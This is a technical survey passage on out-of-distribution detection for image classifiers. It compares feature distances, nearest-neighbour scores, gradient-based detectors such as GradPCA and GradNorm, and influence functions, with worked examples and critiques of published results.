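Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made results worse for three models. One was a ResNet-50, and the other two were Vision Transformers whose features already fitted the assumptions: the one described above and another trained with the same recipe. Normalisation also fixed a weakness in the original distance, which often accepted simple synthetic images such as a plain black square. Such images cause little activity in the network,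 so their feature vectors are short. On 17 tests with these images, three models failed 5, 10 and 14 using the original distance, and none using the normalised one.

Normalising features discards their length, which can help distinguish OOD inputs. Pearce and colleagues found that OOD images tend to have shorter features, which partly explains why softmax confidence works as a detector. Müller and Hein show that this tendency isn't universal, and that where it holds, the plain Mahalanobis distance can wrongly count short features as a sign of normality.

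### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian altogether. Their detector stores the normalised features of all the training images. For a new input it computes the Euclidean distance to each stored vector, sorts the distances, and uses the k-th smallest, r_k(x), as a measure of abnormality:

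score(x) = −r_k(x).

Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so the distance depends only on the angle. Take six reference examples in two dimensions, with trucks at 0°, 10° and 20° and birds at 90°, 100° and 110°. With k = 2, the results for two new inputs are:

- An input at 15° has its two nearest neighbours 5° away on either side, so r₂ = 0.087.
- An input at 55° has its two nearest neighbours 35° away, one of them a truck and the other a bird, so r₂ = 0.60.

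A threshold anywhere between these values separates them. Using k = 2 instead of k = 1 protects against stray training examples. If one mislabelled picture sat at 56°, the input at 55° would have r₁ = 0.017 and look normal, but r₂ would still be 0.60. However, k must not exceed the size of a cluster. With k = 4 and no stray picture, the fourth-nearest neighbour of the input at 15° is a bird, giving r₄ = 1.22, whereas the input at 55° has r₄ = 0.77 and appears more normal. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 per class.

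Storing feature vectors for a random 1% of ImageNet's million images worked as well as storing all of them, with k reduced to 10. The average FPR95 was 54.3% with the sample and 54.7% with the full set. Normalising the vectors mattered far more than how many were stored. Skipping normalisation raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. In that network, ID feature vectors were longer than OOD ones, so without normalisation ID inputs could be far from each other simply because their vectors were long.

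Sun and colleagues report lower error rates with the nearest-neighbour distance than with the Mahalanobis distance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 was 29.2% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 37.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%) but worse on scenes from Places365 (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance averaged 54.7% and the Mahalanobis distance 87.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mahalanobis distance's Gaussian assumption, and a statistical test rejected normality for the features of each class. With thousands of examples, though, such a test can reject normality because of departures too small to affect detection. Müller and Hein found the opposite ranking on their 44 models. The nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, higher than even the unnormalised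 Mahalanobis distance. Which distance does better therefore depends on the networks and test sets.

The nearest-neighbour distance is a density estimate too. About k of the n stored points lie within r_k of the input, and normalised m-dimensional features lie on the surface of a sphere, where a small neighbourhood of radius r_k has a volume proportional to r_k^(m−1). The density is therefore roughly

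p(φ̂(x)) ≈ k / (n · const · r_k^(m−1)).

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier of ID and OOD inputs that uses this density estimate. The proof assumes that OOD features spread evenly over the region where ID features are rare. Real OOD images often violate this assumption, because the network may map them into a cluster of known examples.

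### The Neural Relation Graph

A k-th neighbour uses one distance out of many. Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, add up similarities to the whole reference set, and they take the model's predictions into account as well as its features. Their method began as a way to clean datasets, where an image can be a problem because it has the wrong label or because it doesn't belong there at all. For two labelled examples, the relation is

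r((x_i, y_i), (x_j, y_j)) = 1(y_i = y_j) · k(x_i, x_j),

where the factor 1(y_i = y_j) is +1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ. The similarity k is

k(x_i, x_j) = [max(0, cos(φ(x_i), φ(x_j))) · p_iᵀp_j]^t.

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors, and p_i is the vector of class probabilities for x_i. The product p_iᵀp_j is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two predictions would agree. A truck photograph labeled "bird" has strongly negative relations with other truck photographs, because their features are similar but their labels differ. An outlier has relations close to zero with almost all other inputs.

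To score outliers, Kim, Yun and Song leave out the sign, since a new input has no label to compare. The score for a reference set R is

outlier(x) = 1 / Σ_{z in R} k(x, z),

and higher values mean more abnormal. Suppose there are two classes, and a reference truck has the predicted probabilities (0.90, 0.10). A new truck has a cosine of 0.9 with it and probabilities (0.95, 0.05), so the predictions agree with probability 0.86 and k = 0.77 for t = 1. A strange input with a cosine of 0.6 and probabilities (0.5, 0.5) has k = 0.30. Raising t to 6 turns these values into 0.21 and 0.0007, which makes the sum depend almost entirely on close matches.

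To keep many small similarities from adding up, the authors also set any similarity below 0.03 to zero.

For their outlier experiment, they mixed about 10,000 randomly labeled pictures from another dataset into the 120,000 training images of ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained a Vision Transformer on the mixture and tried to find the added pictures.

| Score | AUROC, scenes from SUN | AUROC, species from iNaturalist |
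|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.708 | 0.706 |
| Energy | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Neural Relation Graph | 0.993 | 0.995 |

Scores computed from the network's output failed, probably because the network had memorized the random labels and made confident predictions. Its features still separated the out-of-distribution inputs from the real classes. This is good evidence for comparing features when the training data are contaminated, but the advantage over nearest-neighbour distance is tiny.

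The gain was larger for ordinary OOD detection on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets combined. The AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.870 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.901 to 0.911 for a larger transformer. On textures, the ResNet-50 did better with the nearest-neighbour distance (0.922 against 0.879). Kim, Yun and Song credit the gain to using relations with all the data instead of a local neighbourhood. The prediction term is another possible cause, because it brings softmax confidence into the score by lowering the similarity of any input the classifier is unsure about. They tested the method without this term only for finding label errors.

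### Checking the answer at every layer

None of the scores so far measures whether the network's earlier computations support its final answer. An adversarial photograph of a truck that the model classifies as a bird may have final features in the middle of the bird cluster, since that is how it gets the wrong label, but its activations somewhere earlier in the network must still have resembled those of trucks.

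*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) stores the activations of the training examples at every layer, together with their labels. For a new input, it finds the k nearest training examples separately at each layer and counts the neighbours whose label differs from the predicted one. The total across all layers is the input's nonconformity.

In a network with three layers and k = 5, a normal truck might have 4, 5 and 5 truck neighbours at the successive layers, which gives a nonconformity of 1. The adversarial truck might have 5 truck neighbours at the first layer, 3 trucks and 2 birds at the second, and 5 birds at the last. Its nonconformity for the answer "bird" is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, all of it from the first two layers, so a detector using only the last layer would miss it.

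*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that the method judges whether a count of 8 is high by comparing it with the counts for a held-out calibration set. The input's credibility is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high. If 40 of 100 calibration examples have a count of 1 or more, the normal truck has a credibility of 0.40. If only 2 have a count of 8 or more, the adversarial one has a credibility of 0.02.

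The neighbours also show a user which training examples the network treats as similar, and at which layer the resemblance changes. For rotated or otherwise transformed images and for images of unknown classes, Papernot and McDaniel report an average credibility below 10%, compared with a softmax confidence of 20–50%. This is at best weak evidence that credibility separates OOD inputs better, because credibility is a rank among normal examples and many normal inputs also have low ranks. Papernot and McDaniel also found that attackers who knew about the check often had to change what the image depicted to get past it.

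Other methods compare an input's whole path through the network. If each layer yields a score, the scores form a curve, and functional data analysis, which treats each curve as a single observation, can detect unusual shapes. An input whose scores rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 would stand out among normal inputs whose scores fall from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, even though both average 0.7. Critical-path methods find the units that contribute most to a prediction and check whether they are the usual ones for that class. An activation monitor records only which units are on or off for known examples, and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every recorded one in more than a set number of units. This comparison takes little computation but ignores how strongly each unit responds.

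### Feature collapse

Distances between features can only reveal differences that the features preserve. Training a classifier to separate the known classes can discard information that doesn't help with that task. As a result, the network can map unfamiliar inputs onto known clusters, a problem called feature collapse.

In a toy example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The value of x₁ determines the class, and x₂ is close to 0 throughout the training data. A network can classify perfectly with the single feature φ(x) = x₁. The OOD input (1, 5) has the same feature value as the training input (1, 0), so no distance, density or neighbour count that uses only φ can tell them apart. Networks rarely discard this much information about real images, but what they discard can produce the kind of overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured. New classes built from familiar features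 pose the same difficulty.

It might seem that tighter class clusters would leave more empty space in which to notice strangers. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this with CenterLoss, an extra training penalty on the distance between each example's features and the centre of its class. (Ray uses "feature collapse" for something else, namely a single direction accounting for most of the variance in the features.)

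The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ray combined 128 features from the second of its four stages, which respond more to texture and colour, with 512 from the last stage, which respond more to the kind of object. Another trained layer reduced these to 512 numbers, which Ray normalised before computing the Mahalanobis distance. A small additional network then combined the distance, the cosine similarity to the closest class mean, and the entropy of the prediction into a final score. Ray trained this network on normal images, random noise and 5,000 house numbers from SVHN, and tested on 21,032 other house numbers, noise, and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The AUROCs below are from one training run of each version.

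| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterLoss, both stages | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| No CenterLoss, both stages | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| CenterLoss, last stage only | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| CenterLoss, both stages, no SVHN in training the score | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

CenterLoss tightened the clusters, raising the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but detection got worse. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave OOD inputs less room to separate from them, or that they make the covariance matrix unreliable, but did not test either explanation separately.

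The effect is uncertain. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0085 in the average AUROC. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is about as large as the observed gap of 0.0117. The gain from adding the earlier stage was smaller, at 0.0096, and came from SVHN and noise, with none on the CIFAR-100 classes. The table shows a higher AUROC on SVHN when the final score was not trained on SVHN, although Ray concludes that this training was important for detecting SVHN. Ray's text also gives 0.891 as the SVHN result, but that is the figure for CIFAR-100.

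Compact clusters don't always harm detection, either. The contrastive loss that Sun and colleagues used makes classes more compact, yet it cut the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour detector from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. Detection depends on where unfamiliar inputs land relative to the clusters, which isn't determined by how tight the clusters are.

As a remedy, Ray proposes leaving out the compactness penalty and including features from an earlier layer. In the toy case, an early layer may still carry x₂ even if the last one has lost it. Using earlier layers also has better support elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 network often separated OOD and adversarial images better than the last layer did, which is consistent with their improved results from combining layers.

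Richer training data can also keep the last layer from discarding as much information. Several of the networks that Müller and Hein tested exist in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one trained first on ImageNet-21K, which is larger and has about 21,000 classes. With Mahalanobis++, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the average FPR95 from 37.5% to 21.0% for one mid-sized network and from 40.1% to 26.7% for another. Some of the gain may come from classes that were treated as unknown in the test but had already appeared in the pretraining data.

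Earlier layers retain more of an image's texture, colour and sharpness, so a detector that relies on them is more likely to flag a blurred truck that the classifier would easily recognise.

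## Comparing inputs by their parameter gradients

Comparing inputs by their activations requires choosing which layers to use and how heavily to weight each one. With parameter gradients, the trained network determines that weighting. Two inputs count as alike if a small training step on one also changes the model's output on the other. Suppose a step raises the "truck" logit for one photograph. If the logit for a second photograph rises just as much, the network relies on the same parameters for both, whereas if it hardly changes, the network processes the two photographs largely separately.

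### From a training step to an inner product

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) expressed this idea as a formula in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. They had trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using badly aligned maps as labels. After three rounds of training and label correction, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attributed this to label errors averaging out over inputs that the network treats as similar, so they needed a way to measure that similarity.

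For a small change δw in the weights, the output at x is approximately

f_{w+δw}(x) ≈ f_w(x) + ∇_w f(x) · δw.

The smallest change that raises f(x) by ε points along the gradient:

δw = ε ∇_w f(x) / ‖∇_w f(x)‖².

The same change alters the output at another input z by about

ε · [∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(z)] / ‖∇_w f(x)‖².

The factor multiplying ε measures how strongly x influences z. Its numerator is symmetric in x and z, though the factor as a whole is not. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is also symmetric, and it lies between −1 and 1.

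In the toy model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the weights equals the input. Let x = (2, 0) and z = (1, 1). The gradient step that raises f(x) by 0.1 is δw = (0.05, 0), which raises f(z) by 0.05. The gradient step that raises f(z) by 0.1 is δw = (0.05, 0.05), which raises f(x) by 0.1. The influence of x on z is therefore 0.5 and the influence of z on x is 1, while the inner product is 2 and the cosine is 0.71 in both directions.

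In a deep network, the gradient combines activations with their effect on the output. If a weight multiplies activation a_i and feeds the result into neuron j, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is a_i(x) d_j(x), where d_j(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the total input to neuron j. For a network that uses each weight only once, the inner product becomes

k(x, z) = Σ_i λ_i(x, z) a_i(x) a_i(z), with λ_i(x, z) = Σ_j d_j(x) d_j(z),

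where j runs over the neurons that receive a_i. Comparing activations directly would use the same products a_i(x) a_i(z), but with a fixed weight for each layer. Suppose an activation equals 3 for both inputs and feeds a single neuron whose effect on the output is 0.5 in both cases. It then contributes 3 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.25. If the neuron is switched off for one of the inputs, the contribution is zero even though the activations are identical.

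Gradients can also differ between inputs whose features are the same, as in the toy example of feature collapse. That model can be written as f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) with u₁ = v = 1 and u₂ = 0, so the feature in brackets equals x₁. For the training input (1, 0) and the OOD input (1, 5), the gradients with respect to (u₁, u₂, v) are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.27. They differ only in the component for u₂, a first-layer weight, so a detector that used only the gradient for v could not distinguish the two inputs.

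Charpiat and colleagues prove that, for ordinary networks with a linear last layer, a cosine of 1 implies equal outputs. If the network also uses each weight only once, equal gradients imply that every activation that affects the output is also equal. Convolutional networks reuse weights across the image, so equal gradients only require certain averages over positions to match. Like the network, the measure is therefore insensitive to where a pattern appears.

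A classifier with C classes has C logits, so fully comparing two inputs gives a C × C matrix of gradient inner products, one for each pair of logits. Charpiat and colleagues normalise this matrix and average its diagonal. This takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes, so detectors usually reduce the output to one number before taking the gradient.

### The neural tangent kernel

The gradient inner product, or neural tangent kernel (NTK), comes from the theory of how networks change during training. The kernel stays fixed during training in an infinitely wide network but changes in a real one. Detectors usually compute it from the final weights.

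Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the kernel to explain where OOD features end up. Under gradient descent, the features of any input x move at the rate

dφ(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) ∂L/∂φ(x_m),

where L is the training loss, x_m is a training example, and Θ holds the inner products between the gradients of the features of x and x_m. The loss terms are the same for every x, so differences in speed come only from Θ. Before training, the features of nearly all inputs lie close to one point. Training then moves ID features away from it, while inputs with little similarity to the training data stay near it.

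Their detector estimates this point by averaging the features of random-noise images, measures each input's distance from it, and flags inputs that are too close. It doesn't need to store training examples or compute parameter gradients. But the distance is only a rough guide to similarity, because contributions from different training examples can cancel. For example, an input similar to both trucks and birds could be pulled in opposing directions and stay near the point.

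### The last layer

The gradient takes a simple form in the last layer, which multiplies the features h by a weight matrix W to produce the logits. (Here h stands for φ(x).) Let p be the vector of class probabilities and y the label, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to W is the outer product

∇_W L = (p − y) hᵀ,

a table whose entry for class c and feature j is (p_c − y_c) h_j. The inner product of two such tables separates into two factors:

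∇_W L · ∇_W L′ = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] × [h · h′].

The first factor compares the errors in the outputs, and the second compares the features. Since a new input has no label, a detector can use the predicted class instead. Suppose two inputs have

- features h = (1, 0) and h′ = (0.8, 0.6)
- probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1) and p′ = (0.6, 0.4).

The classifier predicts class 1 for both inputs, so y = y′ = (1, 0). The output errors are (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.4), with an inner product of 0.08. The inner product of the features is 0.8, so the gradient similarity is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. The output errors point in the same direction and both feature vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the gradients is 0.8.

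A drawback of using the raw inner product for detection is that a less certain input appears more similar to the reference example simply because its loss gradient is longer. If the second input had probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and the same features, the similarity would fall from 0.064 to 0.0016, while the cosine would stay at 0.8. With two classes, the output factor of the cosine is 1 if the predicted classes agree and −1 if they do not. With more classes, it also reflects how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For example, if one truck looks a little like a car and another a little like a bird, their errors might be (−0.2, 0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.5.

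Charpiat and colleagues prefer gradients of the output to gradients of the loss because loss gradients also depend on the training objective. If the labels are noisy, the loss gradients point in random directions at the end of training. The gradient of the largest logit with respect to the last-layer weights W is the feature vector h in the row of the predicted class and zero elsewhere. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is therefore h · h′ if their predicted classes agree and zero otherwise, so gradient similarity in the last layer is feature similarity within a predicted class.

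### NTK alignment

Training tends to give the kernel a structure called NTK alignment, in which gradients from the same class are strongly correlated and those from different classes are almost uncorrelated. Seleznova and colleagues show this in several classifiers by computing the kernel for 12 training images from each of ten classes. With the images sorted by class, the 120 × 120 table has large values in ten square blocks along the diagonal and small values elsewhere.

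If the alignment were perfect, every truck would have the same gradient, equal to the average gradient g_k of its class k. For C classes with m examples each, the kernel matrix can therefore be written as

Θ = (GᵀG ⊗ 1_m 1_mᵀ) + ξ, with G = [g_1, …, g_C].

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry g_k · g_l of the small matrix GᵀG fills an m × m block, and ξ is the remainder. If ξ is small, the gradients of ID inputs lie close to a subspace with at most C dimensions, even if the network has millions of weights. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, likewise found that relatively few directions explained 95% of the variation in parameter gradients for MNIST and CIFAR.

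Alignment describes only ID gradients, so how far OOD gradients lie from the subspace has to be measured. A random vector would almost certainly lie far from such a small subspace. In a million dimensions, only about 0.3% of its length would fall inside a ten-dimensional subspace. OOD gradients may lie closer because they aren't random. They come from the same network and share some of its features.

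### GradPCA

GradPCA, a detector by Seleznova and colleagues, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which ID gradients vary most, then checks how much of a new gradient lies in the subspace those directions span. Applying PCA directly would require a covariance matrix with one row and column per weight, or 4 × 10¹⁴ entries for 20 million weights. Alignment suggests the shortcut of summarising each class by its average gradient.

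The first stage uses labelled ID data:

1. Compute the average gradient g_k for each class and the global average ḡ.
2. Subtract ḡ from each class average and place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix Ḡ.
3. Form the C × C matrix ḠᵀḠ and find its eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Σ. This small matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the huge matrix ḠḠᵀ.
4. Keep the largest eigenvalues, by default enough to account for 99% of the total, and convert their eigenvectors into directions in weight space with U = ḠVΣ^(−1/2).

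For a new input, GradPCA computes the centred gradient ḡ(x) = ∇_w f(x) − ḡ, projects it onto the subspace and compares lengths:

s(x) = ‖UUᵀḡ(x)‖ / ‖ḡ(x)‖.

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. GradPCA flags the input if s(x) falls below a threshold.

For example, a model with three weights and two classes might have average class gradients of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Subtracting the global average, (2, 2, 0), leaves centred averages of (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The 2 × 2 matrix of their dot products has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with eigenvalues 4 and 0. Only the nonzero eigenvalue gives a direction to keep, which is (0.71, −0.71, 0).

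| New input | Gradient | Centred gradient | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (3.2, 1.2, 0.2) | (1.2, −0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 |
| OOD | (2.5, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0, 2) | 0.17 |
| Near the global average | (2.1, 2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.50 |

The last row shows a possible weakness of an angle score. Its gradient is closer to the subspace than the normal input's (a distance of 0.12 compared with 0.35), but its score is much lower because the centred gradient is so short that a small deviation changes its angle a lot. Classical PCA detectors use the distance, but Seleznova and colleagues cite earlier work that found the angle more informative for OOD detection.

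Computing the class averages took about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet on one graphics card. For an ImageNet model, using 10% of the training images gave the same average AUROC as using all of them, 0.90.

GradPCA needs a single output number to differentiate. Seleznova and colleagues name the maximum logit as the default, but they report averaging the logits in their experiments. By default, GradPCA also uses only the gradients for what they call the last hidden layer, or classifier. If these are the weights that turn the features h into C logits, the gradient of the average logit is h/C in every row, whatever the predicted class. GradPCA would then give the same scores as PCA on the class averages of the features. With the maximum logit, h appears only in the row of the predicted class, so the gradient also identifies that class.

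Seleznova and colleagues also argue that an OOD input is less likely to resemble normal inputs in its gradients than in its activations, since gradients have many more dimensions. This argument is weak for the last layer, where each gradient depends only on the features and the outputs. It applies better to earlier layers, and their experiments give it some support. For one CIFAR-10 network, average AUROC rose from 0.929 with the default to 0.964 with the gradients of the third of four blocks of layers. But it fell to 0.544 with the second block and 0.442 with the first, probably because early layers align less strongly. The best layer also varied between networks. For a CIFAR-100 network, one pair of convolutional layers gave 0.972 and the next pair only 0.830, so a user would need suitable validation data to choose well.

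### What the certificate guarantees

Most detectors provide a score without any guarantee about a particular input. Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gradient outside the normal subspace shows that the input is OOD, meaning outside the support of the ID distribution. Let h(x) now stand for any vector computed from x, such as its gradient, and define

S = E[h(X) h(X)ᵀ],

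where the average runs over ID inputs X. Let v be the part of h(x) that lies outside the range of S, the subspace that ID vectors span. The proof has three steps:

1. Because v lies outside the range, vᵀSv = E[(v · h(X))²] = 0. ID vectors therefore have no component along v, except with probability zero.
2. If v isn't zero, then v · h(x) = ‖v‖² > 0. If h is continuous at x, inputs very close to x also have a positive component along v.
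3. If x were in the ID support, ID inputs would fall in that small neighbourhood with positive probability, which contradicts the first step. So x must be OOD.

The certificate is one-sided, because a vector inside the subspace may belong to an ID or an OOD input. If ID vectors span the whole space, the theorem can't certify any input as OOD. Seleznova and colleagues point out that this happens with logits, since the logit vectors for C classes typically span all C dimensions.

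In practice, S has to be estimated. Suppose that the true S has rank C, that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is λ_C, and that the estimate differs from it by at most ε in the spectral norm. Then x is certainly OOD if

‖P̂h(x)‖² / ‖h(x)‖² < 1 − 2ε/(λ_C − ε),

where P̂ projects onto the top C directions of the estimate. With λ_C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.78. With ε = 0.3 it is 0.14, and once ε reaches a third of λ_C it can't certify any input.

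The hardest condition to satisfy is that the true covariance has rank exactly C. The bound allows for errors in estimating S, but not for ID gradients that actually vary in other directions. In the three-weight example, the normal input's gradient has a small third entry. If normal gradients vary even slightly in every direction, S has full rank and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Real gradients do vary within classes. When Seleznova and colleagues replaced the ten class averages with 5,000 individual gradients, average AUROC rose from 0.960 to 0.993 on one CIFAR-10 network and from 0.929 to 0.936 on another. The continuity condition is less of a problem, because almost no inputs lie exactly on the boundaries between linear regions, where a ReLU network's gradient can jump. The theorem therefore explains why GradPCA might work, but a user would need to establish the rank and the value of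 ε before treating an individual alarm as proven.

### Other detectors that compare gradients

GradOrth, which Behpour and colleagues proposed in 2023, also projects gradients onto directions learned from ID data. According to Seleznova and colleagues, it differs from GradPCA in using gradients of the loss with a uniform label, which gives every class the same probability, and in taking its main directions from last-layer activations. They object that these directions are not guaranteed to be the main directions of the gradients. In the last layer, however, gradients and activations are related, because the gradient is the outer product of the output error and the features, so each of its rows is a multiple of the features. Projecting the gradient onto activation directions therefore gives the projected features multiplied by the output error.

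Wu and colleagues (2024) project gradients directly onto the class averages, then train a small classifier on the results and use its energy score. The projection compares an input with known examples, but the final score, like softmax confidence, comes from a classifier's outputs. Seleznova and colleagues note that the class averages are generally not at right angles to one another or aligned with the main directions of variation, so GradPCA solves the small eigenproblem first.

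Some detectors apply standard distance measures to gradients instead of features. One measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's gradient to the gradients of each class. GROOD (2025) takes gradients with respect to an artificial OOD prototype and measures the distance from an input's gradient to its nearest neighbours.

### Detectors that look only for an odd gradient

GradNorm, which Rui Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, has no reference set. It takes the loss gradient with a uniform label u and adds up the absolute values of its entries. In the last layer, this separates into

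‖(p − u) hᵀ‖₁ = ‖p − u‖₁ ‖h‖₁,

so the score is high if the prediction is confident and the features are large. For the two inputs in the last-layer example, it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. GradNorm treats large gradients as normal, and it would accept an OOD input with a confident prediction and large features even if no known example had a similar gradient.

In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite expectation, that unfamiliar inputs should have larger gradients. They treat the gradient as the change a network would need to represent an input properly. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 and 6 has learned curves but not straight lines, so it would need to change more to represent a 1. Since a new input has no label, they compute its gradient using a "confounding label" that combines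 several classes. They report AUROC gains over earlier methods of up to 2.7% for OOD inputs, 19.8% for adversarial inputs and 35.6% for corrupted ones.

Both expectations can hold because the size of a gradient depends on the label used to compute it. With the predicted class as the label, the last-layer gradient in the earlier example has length 0.14 for the confident input and 0.57 for the uncertain one. With a uniform label, the lengths are 0.57 and 0.14, so a large gradient indicates uncertainty in the first case and confidence in the second.

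*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) differentiates the output with respect to the activations in the network's feature maps instead of its weights. Researchers often use such gradients to show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. For a familiar object, many of these gradients are exactly zero, meaning that a small change in the corresponding activation would not affect the predicted class's logit. Chen and colleagues found far fewer zeros for OOD images.

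One version, GAIA-Z, records the share of nonzero gradients in each channel of each layer. If a channel has 16 positions, an in-distribution image with 4 nonzero gradients has a share of 0.25, and an out-of-distribution image with 14 has a share of 0.875. GAIA-Z squares these shares, sums them over all channels and layers, and takes the square root, so a high score means an abnormal input. A second version, GAIA-A, looks for unusually large average gradients in each channel.

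Both versions need ID data only to set a threshold, which makes GAIA easy to apply. However, GAIA depends on the network having the expected pattern of zeros. In tests by Seleznova and colleagues, GAIA-Z had an average AUROC of 0.886 on one CIFAR-100 network and 0.640 on another.

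## Comparing inputs by their response to weight perturbations

The gradient inner product treats all directions in weight space equally. Training data constrain some directions far more than others, so a small step in one direction may greatly increase the training loss while a large step in another barely changes it. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, adjust the importance of each direction to account for this difference. Recent versions perturb the weights at random while keeping the training loss low, then measure how much the losses on two inputs rise and fall together.

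### The classical influence function

An influence function estimates how the loss on an input x would change if one training example i were given slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model with the new weighting would measure this change directly, but doing so for every example would take far too long.

Let L(w) be the sum of the training losses ℓ_i(w), and let w* be the trained weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how steeply the loss curves upward in that direction. Write g_i and g_x for the loss gradients of i and x at w*. The estimate takes three steps:

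1. If w* is a minimum of the training loss, then ∇L(w*) = 0.
2. Giving example i a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by some δw. At the new minimum, Hδw + εg_i ≈ 0, so δw ≈ −εH⁻¹g_i.
3. This shift changes the loss on x by about g_x · δw.

Dividing the change by ε gives

influence of i on x = −g_xᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

A negative value means that extra weight on i would lower the loss on x. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the negative of the gradient inner product. The inverse divides each component by the curvature in that direction, because an example can move the weights further where doing so raises the loss on the rest of the data less.

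For neural networks, H usually has no inverse. For example, suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained with the loss ½(f(x) − y)² on ten examples that all have x = (1, 0). The outputs on these examples depend only on w₁, so the data don't constrain w₂. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0, and the zero entry makes it impossible to invert. Real networks also have weight changes that don't affect the outputs because of how the networks are structured. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.

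The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI for some small γ. With γ = 0.1, the inverse of the toy model's damped H has diagonal entries of about 0.1 and 10. The 10 comes entirely from γ, so the user's choice of γ determines the result in the directions about which the data give no information.

H is also hard to work with because it has one row and one column per weight. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two smaller matrices. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approximation introduces an error that more data cannot remove. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers.

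### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse by considering many settings of the weights instead of one. The Bayesian influence function starts from a probability distribution that favours weights with low training loss:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ_i β_i ℓ_i(w)) φ(w).

Here φ is a prior distribution over the weights, and β_i is the importance of example i, normally 1. The influence of i on x is now the rate at which the average loss on x changes with β_i. Differentiating the average gives

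∂E[ℓ_x]/∂β_i = −(E[ℓ_x ℓ_i] − E[ℓ_x] E[ℓ_i]) = −Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_i).

Raising β_i makes weights that have high loss on example i less probable. If those weights also tend to have high loss on x, the average loss on x falls.

The low-loss weights of a network are spread over a vast region, while users normally want to study the one network they have trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a prior centred on the trained weights:

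p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term keeps the training loss low, and the inverse temperature β sets how strictly it does so. The second term keeps w close to w*, and the localisation strength γ sets how tightly. In directions where changing the weights does not affect the training loss, only the second term acts, and the weights vary with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 10,000.

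### The link to gradient similarity

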